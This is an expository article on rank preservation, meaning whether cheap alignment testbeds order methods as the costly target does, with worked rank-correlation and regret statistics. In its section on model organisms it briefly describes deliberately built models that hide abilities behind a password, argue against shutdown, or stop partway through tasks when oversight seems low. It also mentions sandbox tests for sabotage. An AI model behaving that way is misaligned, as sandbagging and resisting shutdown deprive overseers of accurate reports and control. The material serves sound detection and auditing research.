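# Rank preservation as the test of whether a cheap alignment testbed is valid

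## What does it mean for a cheap testbed to rank methods correctly?

Rank preservation means that competing methods come out in the same order in a cheap test setting as in the expensive setting it stands for. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, rely on it whenever they try out a training technique or a safety check on something smaller or more artificial than the system they care about. They expect the better method to come out ahead in the cheap experiment, though they seldom expect the experiment to reproduce the real numbers.

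Suppose a team has two methods, A and B, for training a language model to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. Training the full-size model with either method and paying people to rate the results takes two months and most of the budget, so the team can only try one. It first tests both over a weekend on a model a hundredth of the size, with another language model replacing the human raters. A beats B, so the team uses A on the full-size model. This choice is right if A would also have beaten B at full size, even if the two models' refusal rates differ. The team will never find out whether it was right, because it never runs B at full size.

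The small model with its simulated raters is a testbed, the cheap setting in which people compare methods. The full-size model with human raters is the target setting, the expensive or future setting that the decision is about. A method is whatever is being compared, whether a training algorithm, a dataset, a tool for auditing models, a robot's control policy or a finished model. A rank flip occurs when method A wins in the testbed but method B would win in the target setting.

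### Three claims about a testbed

People who defend a testbed may be making any of three claims. Absolute agreement means its scores match those in the target setting. Rank preservation means it puts methods in the same order as the target setting does. A worst-case bound means the testbed is harder than the target setting, so success in the testbed implies success in the target. The invented scores below, out of 100 with higher better, show how one claim can be true when another is false.

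| Method | Target setting | Easy testbed | Close testbed | Hard testbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 95 | 64 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 88 | 65 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 81 | 51 | 48 |

The easy testbed gets every method's score wrong, by 28 points on average, but ranks the methods in the correct order. The close testbed is off by only 4 points on average, but it ranks B above A, so a team that relies on it loses ten points in the target setting. The hard testbed underestimates every score, so if 45 is good enough, any method that reaches 45 there is safe to use. But the best method ranks last in the hard testbed and falls short of 45, so the team can conclude very little from a failure there.

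The arithmetic behind this is short. Write each testbed score as the target score plus an error. Then

testbed gap between A and B = target gap + (error on A − error on B).

Any error that the two methods share cancels out when they are compared. The easy testbed overstates A's score by 25 points and B's by 28, and a difference of 3 cannot overturn a true gap of 10. The close testbed understates A's score by 6 points and overstates B's by 5, and that difference of 11 is enough to reverse the order. So only unequal errors can change a ranking, and the smaller the true gap between two methods, the smaller the difference in error needed to reverse them. Absolute agreement does guarantee the order if every error is smaller than half the true gap.

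Both patterns occur in practice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers, and ran existing models on them. According to Koyejo's *Compass and certificate*, accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, with the order of the models almost unchanged. This matches the easy testbed in the table. On another of the new test sets, where a model was scored as correct if any of its five guesses was the right label, the thirteen best models lost only 0.5 to 1.0 points each, but four pairs of adjacently ranked models swapped places. The models in each pair had been at most a tenth of a point apart on the original test, and their margins of error overlap, so the swaps may be chance. Even so, they show that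 a small average error does little to guarantee the order of nearly tied models.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) concludes from the ImageNet record that a claim about rankings is "more modest and better supported" than one about absolute error rates. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) proposes judging a robotics simulator primarily by how likely a method that wins in simulation is to win on a real robot, and secondarily by how realistic the simulator looks.

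The worst-case bound comes from a tradition closer to security testing. It needs one method and one pass mark rather than a comparison between methods. Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, gives the example of password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The reasoning is that if a technique for drawing out hidden abilities works on a model built to resist it, it should work on a real model that resists less. Ward wrote that the "hope" is for the built model to be strictly harder. A commenter objected that hope is a bad basis for security, and the reply was that researchers should have good reason to believe the problem is harder. Another commenter held that such models can demonstrate that a failure exists but can never prove that one doesn't. That objection seems right wherever the real system might fail in a way that nobody built into the test.

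### Four kinds of testbed

Simulated people are language models that replace human raters or users. Human judgement is slow and expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of a smaller ratings contract at about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, and warns that teams usually have to throw out a good part of the early batches. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated crowdworkers for about a fiftieth of the human price.

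Small models are ordinary language models with fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Toy models are networks trained on an artificial task simple enough to understand fully. Researchers use both in place of training runs that few groups can afford, or models larger than any that exist. A precedent from computer vision is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Model builders searched for good network designs on it, then scaled the promising ones up to ImageNet. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, later checks found that popular models rank in largely the same order on both datasets.

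A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train or prompt to have a known fault. It stands in for a model that developed the fault by itself, which may not exist yet. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted faults because the truth about natural misalignment is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five model organisms, all made from one open model with eight billion parameters. One argues against shutting AI systems down, and another completes 25% to 60% of a list of tasks and stops. Each misbehaves only when its standing instructions suggest low oversight. Each also has a matching control trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers, so anyone testing a detection tool knows which model of the pair has the fault.

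The term "model organism" comes from biology, where it means a species such as the lab mouse. *On model organisms*, a post on the borrowed term, argues that a closer parallel is the disease model, such as a strain of mice that reliably gets cancer, though its tumours may not be much like human ones. How a fault was introduced may also matter. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites earlier work in which the results of interpretability research, the study of a network's internal workings, depended "strongly and unpredictably" on the model organism's training recipe. If that holds for auditing tools too, the same tools could rank differently on two organisms with the same fault.

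Sandboxed agents are AI systems that act through tools, for instance by running code or sending email, inside a closed copy of a working environment with invented files and accounts. The sandbox replaces live use, so researchers can test whether an agent sabotages its operators without the risk that it deletes real records, leaks data or spends money.

A testbed that imitates people, tools or a physical environment is also a simulator. Examples include simulated raters, sandboxes and the virtual rooms in which roboticists test navigation. Researchers often combine different kinds of testbed. The team in the opening case used both a small model and simulated raters, and either could have caused different amounts of error in the results for A and B.

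### The training terms

Many of the methods that alignment researchers compare start from a network trained in two stages. A developer first trains it on a large amount of text, then trains it to imitate good answers to example instructions. The second stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Next, the developer collects preference data, which consists of thousands of choices between two answers to the same instruction. A rater marks the better answer in each pair, though Lambert notes that this answer may still be incorrect.

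A reward model is a network that learns from these choices to score any answer. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₀ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)), where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give even odds.

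Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses those scores. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it near its starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the SFT model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the KL divergence. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model itself so that, relative to the starting model, preferred answers become more probable than rejected ones.

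Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. The model writes n answers, and the user gets the one with the highest reward score. This moves computation from training to use, and the amount can be large. Dubois and colleagues, for example, set n to 1,024 by default.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model using fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The developer freezes the network's original weights, which form large matrices, and for each chosen matrix W trains two thin matrices whose product adds a correction to W. The correction, called an adapter, is small enough to store and swap, so one base model could yield all five model organisms described above and their five controls.

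An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare answers. It can supply preference data or evaluate finished models, typically by win rate, the share of instructions on which the judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. Judges are biased in their own favour, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out. This bias can raise some models' scores but not others', which can change their ranking.

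### A ranking holds for a particular set of methods

Rank preservation is a property of a testbed, a target setting and a set of methods together. In the table above, the close testbed puts B and C in the right order, so it is reliable for a team choosing between those two. Adding A makes it rank the wrong method first. If we also add ten methods that score near zero everywhere, the testbed orders nearly every pair correctly and the overall agreement looks excellent, but it still ranks the wrong method first.

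Freiesleben and Zezulka express this dependence as M(F) ∧ A → I, which means that measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. They treat validity as a property of the inference, not the instrument, so the same scores can support one conclusion but not another.

The measured agreement also depends on which systems are compared. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for library-catalogue tasks, compares its ranking of 24 models with the rankings from two collections of real records. It estimates margins of error by redrawing the set of models at random, to test whether the order would hold for a different panel. On an earlier, smaller panel, the rank correlations (where 1 means identical order) were 0.877 and 0.777, and both shifted slightly as the panel grew. In AlpacaFarm, excluding the systems that its developers did not train themselves lowers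 the rank correlation from 0.98 to 0.94.

Larger changes in the set can disrupt rankings more. The models whose ImageNet rankings carried over had learned from the same photographs. Language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed text, and some have seen far more material resembling a given test than others, so a weaker model may score higher because it is better prepared. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory orders even when the benchmarks aim to measure similar skills. The paper proposes giving every model the same fine-tuning on the test's subject before the test, which makes their preparation more nearly equal. However, the test then measures how good a model could become rather than how good it is now.

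Koyejo calls the ImageNet result "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks", and the same caution applies to any testbed that has passed a validation check. Such a check requires paired measurement, which means running the same set of methods, the validation panel, in both the testbed and the target setting. Kadian and colleagues used a panel of nine navigation models on one type of robot. But research teams mostly turn to a testbed to evaluate a new method, which was not on the panel. How far the earlier agreement extends to the new method depends on whether the testbed's errors affect it as they affected the panel methods.

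## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

Paired measurement gives a research team two lists of scores. Several statistics summarize the agreement between the lists as a single number, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same testbed. Some depend on the size of the gaps between methods' scores, some only on the order of the methods, and some on how much a team would lose by trusting the testbed. The invented scores below, out of 100, illustrate all of them.

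| Method | Target score | Testbed score | Target rank | Testbed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 62 | 41 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 59 | 43 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 40 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The testbed places A and E correctly but puts B, the true runner-up, behind C and D.

### Correlating scores and correlating ranks

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how close the methods lie to a straight line on a plot of testbed score against target score. If xᵢ is the target score of method i, yᵢ is its testbed score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

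r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The result lies between −1 and 1. In the example it is 0.98, which looks nearly perfect, even though three of the five methods have the wrong rank. Each term in the numerator multiplies two distances from the average, so methods far from the average contribute the most. Of the total of 554, E contributes 375, A contributes 170, and B, C and D together contribute less than 10.

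Pearson's r is also lower when the relation between simulated and real scores is curved, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly, as Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They add that when all the policies perform about equally well in reality, small random differences can change r drastically.

Spearman's rho, ρ, is Pearson's r applied to the ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

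ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks and n is the number of methods. B is two places out and C and D one place each, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Because of the squaring, one method that is four places out counts as much as sixteen methods that are one place out.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau, τ, compares the methods two at a time. A pair is concordant if both settings put it in the same order and discordant if its order flips. Then

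τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / [n(n − 1)/2].

Five methods make ten pairs. B–C and B–D flip, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60.

Pairwise decision accuracy is the share of concordant pairs, here 80%. Without ties it carries the same information as τ, since

pairwise decision accuracy = (1 + τ)/2,

and the share of wrongly ordered pairs is (1 − τ)/2, as *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also notes. The two scales are easy to confuse. A testbed that tosses a coin for each pair gets a τ of 0 but an accuracy of 50%, so an accuracy of 60% is a weak result.

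Ties need a rule. One variant, tau-b, is

τ_b = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)],

where P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T counts pairs that tie only in the testbed, and U counts pairs that tie only in the target. *Ties Matter* (2023), on metrics for machine translation, proposes a simpler rule, under which a pair is correct if the metric either orders it as human raters do or predicts a tie where they gave one.

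Exact ties are rare when each score averages hundreds of test items, but gaps too small to distinguish from chance are common. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, deal with them through soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems they shuffle the item scores between the two systems many times and record p, the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. A p near 0 means strong evidence that the first system is better, a p near 1 means strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means that nobody can tell. They do this once with the human ratings and once with the automatic metric, and the pair earns

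1 − |p from the target − p from the testbed|.

If human raters cannot separate two systems (p = 0.5) but the metric scores one clearly higher (p = 0.01), the pair scores 0.51. Under ordinary pairwise accuracy, the pair's score would be 1 or 0 depending on which system the raters happened to score higher, even though that difference is meaningless.

Ordinary pairwise accuracy is also coarse. Five methods make only ten pairs, so it moves in steps of ten percentage points. Thompson and colleagues found that in a 2022 English–German comparison with 14 translation systems, 21 metrics took only 11 distinct values, and five of the metrics had the same value. Soft pairwise accuracy gave every metric its own value, and across six such comparisons it raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics by 31% on average.

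### The cost of a wrong pair

Rank correlations count a swap between two nearly equal methods the same as a swap between a good method and a bad one. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which the testbed ranks the five methods perfectly except for one swap between neighbours, and it includes two further measures.

| Swapped pair | True gap | ρ | Pairwise accuracy | Selection regret | Mean maximum rank violation |
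|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.90 | 90% | 8 | 3.2 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.90 | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |
| D and E | 19 | 0.90 | 90% | 0 | 7.6 |

Selection regret is what a team loses by adopting the testbed's favourite:

regret = best target score on the panel − target score of the method that the testbed ranks first.

In the original example it is 0, because the testbed picks A. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had to choose among control policies trained from logged data without trying each one out. They argue that this requires only a good ranking or low regret, not accurate estimates of each policy's value. On their simulated humanoid tasks, the value estimates produced during training made one algorithm's policies look the best when they were the worst.

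Paine and colleagues also define regret at k, which is the regret that remains when a team runs the testbed's top k methods in the target setting and keeps the best. If A is removed from the example, the testbed ranks C first, for a regret of 2 points. Running the top two, C and D, still leaves a regret of 2 points, and the team finds B only by running all three. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on healthcare, uses this measure together with rank correlation to judge whether a first stage that needs little computation can produce a good shortlist for a second.

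Li and colleagues devised mean maximum rank violation to weight each flip by its true gap. For methods i and j,

violation(i, j) = |xᵢ − xⱼ| if the testbed reverses the pair, and 0 otherwise.

The measure takes the largest violation each method is involved in and averages these over all methods. B and D have their worst flip with each other, a true gap of 3 points. C's only flip is with B, a gap of 2. A and E have no flips, so they count as 0. The average is (0 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 0)/5 = 1.6 points, so the testbed's mistakes are small even though ρ is only 0.70.

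Testbeds with the same ρ can differ in the size of their ranking errors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot policies on real hardware and in three simulators. Two of its comparisons have a ρ of exactly 0.70. The mean maximum rank violation is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points of real success rate, in one and 0.102, more than four times as much, in the other.

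The measure is in the units of the target score, so a threshold that suits one target may not suit another. It also treats swaps at the bottom of the ranking the same as swaps at the top, so the D–E swap looks the worst of the three in the table, though it would not affect a team that only wanted the best method.

### Easy comparisons and outliers

The high correlations in the example depend on easy comparisons with A and E, which are at the extremes. If we drop A and E, ρ falls from 0.70 to −0.50 and Pearson's r from 0.98 to −0.79. The testbed correctly orders all seven pairs that involve A or E, but only one of the three pairs among B, C and D.

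Researchers in machine translation have met this problem. Their testbed is an automatic metric, which scores translations in seconds, and their target is human judgement. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the 2019 results of the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares metrics with human ratings of competing systems each year. Two of the 22 English–German systems were outliers. Without them, BLEU's Pearson correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Removing two of the eleven English–Kazakh systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

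To identify outliers, Mathur and colleagues take each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by 1.483 times the median of those distances. They discard any system whose result exceeds 2.5. In the example, the median target score is 60 and the median distance is 2, so the rule removes only A, with a result of 3.4, and E, with 6.7.

Discarding outliers can also hide important results. Most metrics scored one poor Gujarati–English system too highly, and removing it hid this error by raising BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. In the example, removing A hides the testbed's most useful result, that it identified the clear winner. It is therefore better to report the figures both with and without outliers.

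Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, kept all the systems but looked only at pairs with similar metric scores. They surveyed recent papers and found that a new summarisation system typically beat earlier ones by about 0.5 points on ROUGE, a metric that counts overlap with a human-written summary. Over all pairs, ROUGE's τ with human judgement was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on another. Over pairs within 0.5 points, it was 0.08 and 0.0. ROUGE therefore did little better than chance on the comparisons researchers were making. For BERTScore, which compares summaries through a language model's internal representations, τ on the first dataset fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores.

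These are rough estimates. The first dataset has 16 systems, which form 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains 24 pairs. Deutsch and colleagues warn that there may be too few human judgements to separate such similar systems reliably. But results in translation were similar. Mathur and colleagues found that a BLEU gain of one to two points, typical of published work, matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time.

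Thompson and colleagues recount that the conference organisers changed their measure several times in response to such problems. They used Spearman's ρ until 2013, then moved to Pearson's r because ρ penalised swaps between near-equal systems as heavily as any other swaps. In 2021 they adopted pairwise accuracy, partly because outliers had too much influence on r, but this brought back the problem with near-equal systems. They chose soft pairwise accuracy in 2024.

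Two rankings can also correlate highly overall but have very different items at the top. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares a leaderboard of AI models with a version of it that controls for statistical noise. The two rankings have a ρ of 0.86 and a τ of 0.66, yet only one model from the original top 1% stays in the top 1%. Of the models in the original bottom 1%, 64% stay in the bottom 1%.

### Chance and noise

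A testbed that ranked five methods at random would have about a 12% chance (14 of the 120 possible orders) of agreeing with the target at least as well as the one in the example, whether measured by ρ or τ. The chance of doing at least as well falls below one in twenty only if the testbed's order matches the target's exactly or differs by a single swap between neighbours. Correlations over smaller sets are even less reliable. Mathur and colleagues found that for German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 on the top four.

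Random error in the scores adds to the problem. Suppose that every score carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The chance that two measured scores come out in the wrong order is

Φ(−true gap / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The error can be substantial. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, retrained language models with a billion parameters from different random starting points and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks. With s = 2, a single run of each method in the target setting would put C above B 24% of the time, though it would almost never put B above A. With an average of three runs per method, which is how Magnusson and colleagues settled the true winner in each pair, the risk for B and C falls to 11%.

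Noise in either setting pulls measured agreement towards chance. If a testbed had the same true gap between B and C as the target and the same noise, single runs in the two settings would agree on that pair only 64% of the time, even though the testbed had no systematic fault. A derivation in *STRABLE* (2026) shows that the expected τ between two independent benchmarks rises as the gaps between models widen and as the noise shrinks. These results assume that noise in the two settings is independent. If both settings use the same test questions, those questions can happen to favour the same method in both and inflate the measured agreement.

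A team should therefore compare a testbed's agreement with the highest it could have reached, not with 1. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates this ceiling by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the target's own test items and computing the τ between each sample's ranking and the full ranking. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates a similar ceiling for correlation with human ratings, and shows that the square of this ceiling estimates the correlation between two rounds of the same ratings. If two rounds correlate at 0.64, for example, even a perfect predictor of the true scores would correlate with the ratings at only 0.80.

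Teams can usually reduce noise more easily in the testbed than in the target. Deutsch and colleagues resampled the 100 documents that people had judged and got a 95% interval for one ROUGE variant's τ that ran from −0.09 to 0.84, which is compatible with a useless metric or a very good one. Computing the metrics on all 11,490 test documents, which required no more human judgments, narrowed the intervals by an average of 51% on one dataset and 16% on the other. The human rankings remained unstable, however, and two rankings from different samples of documents agreed at a τ of at most about 0.8 to 0.85.

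### Which benchmarks support correct decisions

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether a benchmark's own statistics can predict how well it guides choices. They used models from the *DataDecide* project, trained on 25 different collections of text, and evaluated them on 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark they measured how often small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, put two collections in the same order as models with a billion parameters did. They then computed

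signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across the models,

noise = standard deviation / average, over one model's last few checkpoints.

Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training, so this estimate of noise needs no extra training runs. To check it, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models from different random starting points and ten more with the data in different orders. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise between starting points and between data orders (R² of 0.82 and 0.86).

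The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither did so alone. CommonsenseQA and MMLU, two question-answering benchmarks, spread the models about equally, with signals of 0.056 and 0.054. But CommonsenseQA had more than twice the noise, and comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the right choice in 69% of pairs there, against 89% on MMLU.

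The table gives more examples, listing the signal-to-noise ratio of the billion-parameter models and the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models, first with the benchmark's usual score and then with bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model assigns to the text of the correct answer.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Decision accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy |
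|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93% | 64.6 | 93% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 89% | 35.9 | 92% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55% | 48.0 | 80% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 51% | 88.6 | 90% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 1.2 | 46% | 7.0 | 77% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 60% | 29.0 | 62% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, small models solve so few problems that choosing training data by their usual scores is no better than chance. Bits per byte still distinguishes these models, and it improved decision accuracy on 90% of all the benchmarks. However, Heineman and colleagues applied the same score to the small and the large models. The 90% decision accuracy on Minerva MATH therefore measures how well small models predict which large model assigns more probability to correct answers, which may not be the one that solves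 more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested predictions of which large model solves more problems, and found that probability scores from small models were near chance on mathematics.

The ratio's other limit is that a ranking can be repeatable and still wrong. A high ratio shows only that the ranking would probably come out the same if the team measured it again. SQuAD, for example, separates models clearly, but its small-scale rankings are right only 60% of the time.

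Heineman and colleagues also tried keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full benchmark. Ten of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so flawed questions may explain part of the noise. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Adding questions helped less once a benchmark had about 1,000, and 1,000 questions from ARC Easy led to better decisions than all of MMLU, which is more than ten times as large.

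### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the team wants to know. The last two columns give the values for the example, first with all five methods and then with only the three close ones.

| Question | Measure | All five | B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do testbed scores rise in a straight line with target scores? | Pearson's r | 0.98 | −0.79 |
| Is the whole order similar, with large displacements counting most? | Spearman's ρ | 0.70 | −0.50 |
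| How often does the testbed pick the better of two methods? | Pairwise decision accuracy (Kendall's τ) | 80% (0.60) | 33% (−0.33) |
| How much does a team lose by adopting the testbed's favourite? | Selection regret | 0 | 2 |
| How large are the true gaps that the testbed reverses? | Mean maximum rank violation | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Selection regret is closest to the decision most teams face, but it depends only on which method the testbed ranks first. A testbed that ranked five methods at random would still pick the best one a fifth of the time. A team that plans to compare similar methods also needs the pairwise accuracy on pairs about as close as those it will compare.

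## When is the right order enough, and when are true magnitudes needed?

Suppose that a testbed ranks a set of methods exactly as the target setting does, although its scores are far from the true ones. A team can then choose among the methods without knowing how good any of them is. The argument has three premises:

1. The team will adopt exactly one method from a fixed list.
2. It wants the method with the highest target score, and no other difference between the methods matters to it.
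3. The testbed puts the methods in the same order as the target setting.

It follows that the testbed's winner is the method the team wants. The magnitudes drop out because an increasing transformation of the scores never changes the winner. If g is an increasing function, then

g(score of A) > g(score of B) exactly when score of A > score of B.

Target scores of 70, 60 and 50 therefore lead to the same choice as 7, 6 and 5, or as the squares 4,900, 3,600 and 2,500. The team doesn't need the whole order to be correct, since mistakes further down the list don't change its choice if the best method comes first.

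Many real decisions don't fit these premises. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from a score or rank to a decision as a separate inference with its own conditions. The decision rule has to reflect what is useful for the purpose, treat subgroups fairly and not harm the wider system, and a correct ranking doesn't show that the rule meets any of these conditions.

### Decisions that the order cannot settle

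A developer deciding whether to release a model needs true magnitudes, because even the best candidate may not be good enough. If the developer will accept a success rate of at most 1% for dangerous requests, it needs to know whether the top candidate's true rate is 0.5% or 5%, since that candidate could rank first with either.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to AI agents, shows that judges can agree on the order of results but disagree on whether a model meets a fixed standard. Three LLM judges ranked 1,602 runs by nine models in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the judges put two models above the level that the scoring guide sets at 8 points, but the third judge's highest average for any model was 7.90. A team with a pass mark of 8 would therefore release a model or reject all nine depending on which judge it used.

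Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain this difference through errors that the systems share. If all the systems face the same tasks, harder tasks lower every absolute score but don't change the order. Across the benchmarks they studied, the reliability of rankings of complete agent systems was between 0.935 and 0.994, measured as the squared correlation between the systems' measured scores and the scores they would average over all tasks of the same kind. High reliability in this sense doesn't guarantee that the scores correctly show whether a system meets a pass mark.

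A ranking can show that a method is acceptable if it includes a model whose risk is known. Suppose the developer has measured one model in the target setting and found its risk acceptable. Any method that ranks above this model in the testbed is also acceptable, provided the testbed orders that pair correctly. A method that ranks below it may or may not be acceptable.

Weighing safety against cost or capability requires magnitudes unless one method is at least as good as the other on every count. Suppose method A blocks more dangerous requests than method B but also refuses more harmless ones. Correct rankings on both counts show only that there is a trade-off. If A blocks ten more of every hundred dangerous requests and refuses one more of every hundred harmless ones, it is probably the better choice. If the numbers are reversed, it may not be.

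A team also needs true magnitudes to decide whether a gain justifies any spending. If a new method beats the current one in a rank-preserving testbed, it also beats it in the target setting, but the gain could be 0.2 points or 8. The team can measure the gain by running the testbed's top-ranked method and the current one in the target setting. The ranking still saves money, because the team doesn't have to run the other candidates there.

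### Averaging over several tasks

A testbed can rank methods correctly on every task and still get their ranking by average score wrong. In this invented example, method X wins task one and method Y wins task two in both settings.

| Setting | Method | Task one | Task two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | X | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Target | Y | 70 | 45 | 57.5 |
| Testbed | X | 52 | 20 | 36 |
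| Testbed | Y | 50 | 40 | 45 |

In the target setting, X beats Y by 10 points on task one and loses by 5 on task two, so X has the higher average. In the testbed, X still wins task one and loses task two, but the margins are 2 points and 20 points, so Y's average is 9 points higher. A team that adopts Y because of the testbed average will score 2.5 points lower on average in the target setting than it would with X.

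The average keeps its order if the testbed changes all gaps by the same factor. Write

testbed score on task t = aₜ + b × target score on task t,

where b is positive and the same for every task. The gap between two methods' testbed averages is then b times the gap between their target averages. The constant aₜ can vary, so a testbed may be too easy on one task and too hard on another without doing any harm. It must not exaggerate the differences on one task more than on another.

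Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the flip, because each task's ranks are the same in both settings. But X and Y would then tie with an average rank of 1.5, and the team would no longer know that X's win is larger than its loss.

The ranking also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) added four copies of one benchmark's scores to a collection covering 354 models, and did this separately for each of eight benchmarks. The copies contained no new information, but models moved an average of 5.9 places when every benchmark counted equally. A weighting that accounts for how closely benchmarks cluster reduced this to 0.6 places.

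A team that wants a general ranking still has good reason to average across benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a ranking of models across diverse kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75. But if the team averages, it needs a testbed that gets the relative size of the gaps between scores right, as well as their direction.

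### Why order is easier to estimate than value

Engineers who compare designs by simulation can choose between them by rank, an approach called ordinal optimisation. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, trace it to Ho and colleagues, who observed in 1992 that simulations reveal the order of several averages sooner than the averages themselves. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, compares this to holding a box in each hand, when most people can tell which is heavier but struggle to say by how much.

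The mathematical reason is that the two kinds of error shrink at different speeds. When a team averages n independent runs of each method, the typical error in a score falls in proportion to 1/√n. For well-behaved noise, the chance of picking the wrong method falls exponentially, roughly as

e^(−nI),

where I is larger when the true gap is wide and the noise is small. When the true gap equals one standard deviation of normal noise, as in the earlier example of B and C, single runs give the wrong order 24% of the time. Four runs of each method lower this risk to 8% and sixteen to 0.2%. Going from one run to sixteen cuts the typical error in each score to a quarter, but it cuts the risk of a wrong order to about a hundredth.

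Ordinal optimisation also relaxes the goal from finding the best design to finding a good one. The textbook chapter suggests a spreadsheet demonstration with 200 designs, numbered from best to worst. Each design's true score is its number, so lower is better, and its observed score adds a random error between 0 and 100. The design with the best observed score is truly the best only about one time in eight. But about five of the twelve designs with the best observed scores belong to the true top twelve, and at least one almost certainly does. Twelve designs drawn at random would include at least one of the true top twelve only 53% of the time.

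A similar pattern appears in AI benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts models' scores on benchmarks they have not been run on. Predictions based on scores from five other benchmarks were typically off by 3.9 points, but they put models in the right order 92.1% of the time when the models were at least five points apart on the same benchmark.

More runs reduce only random error, so they can't correct a testbed that systematically favours the worse method.

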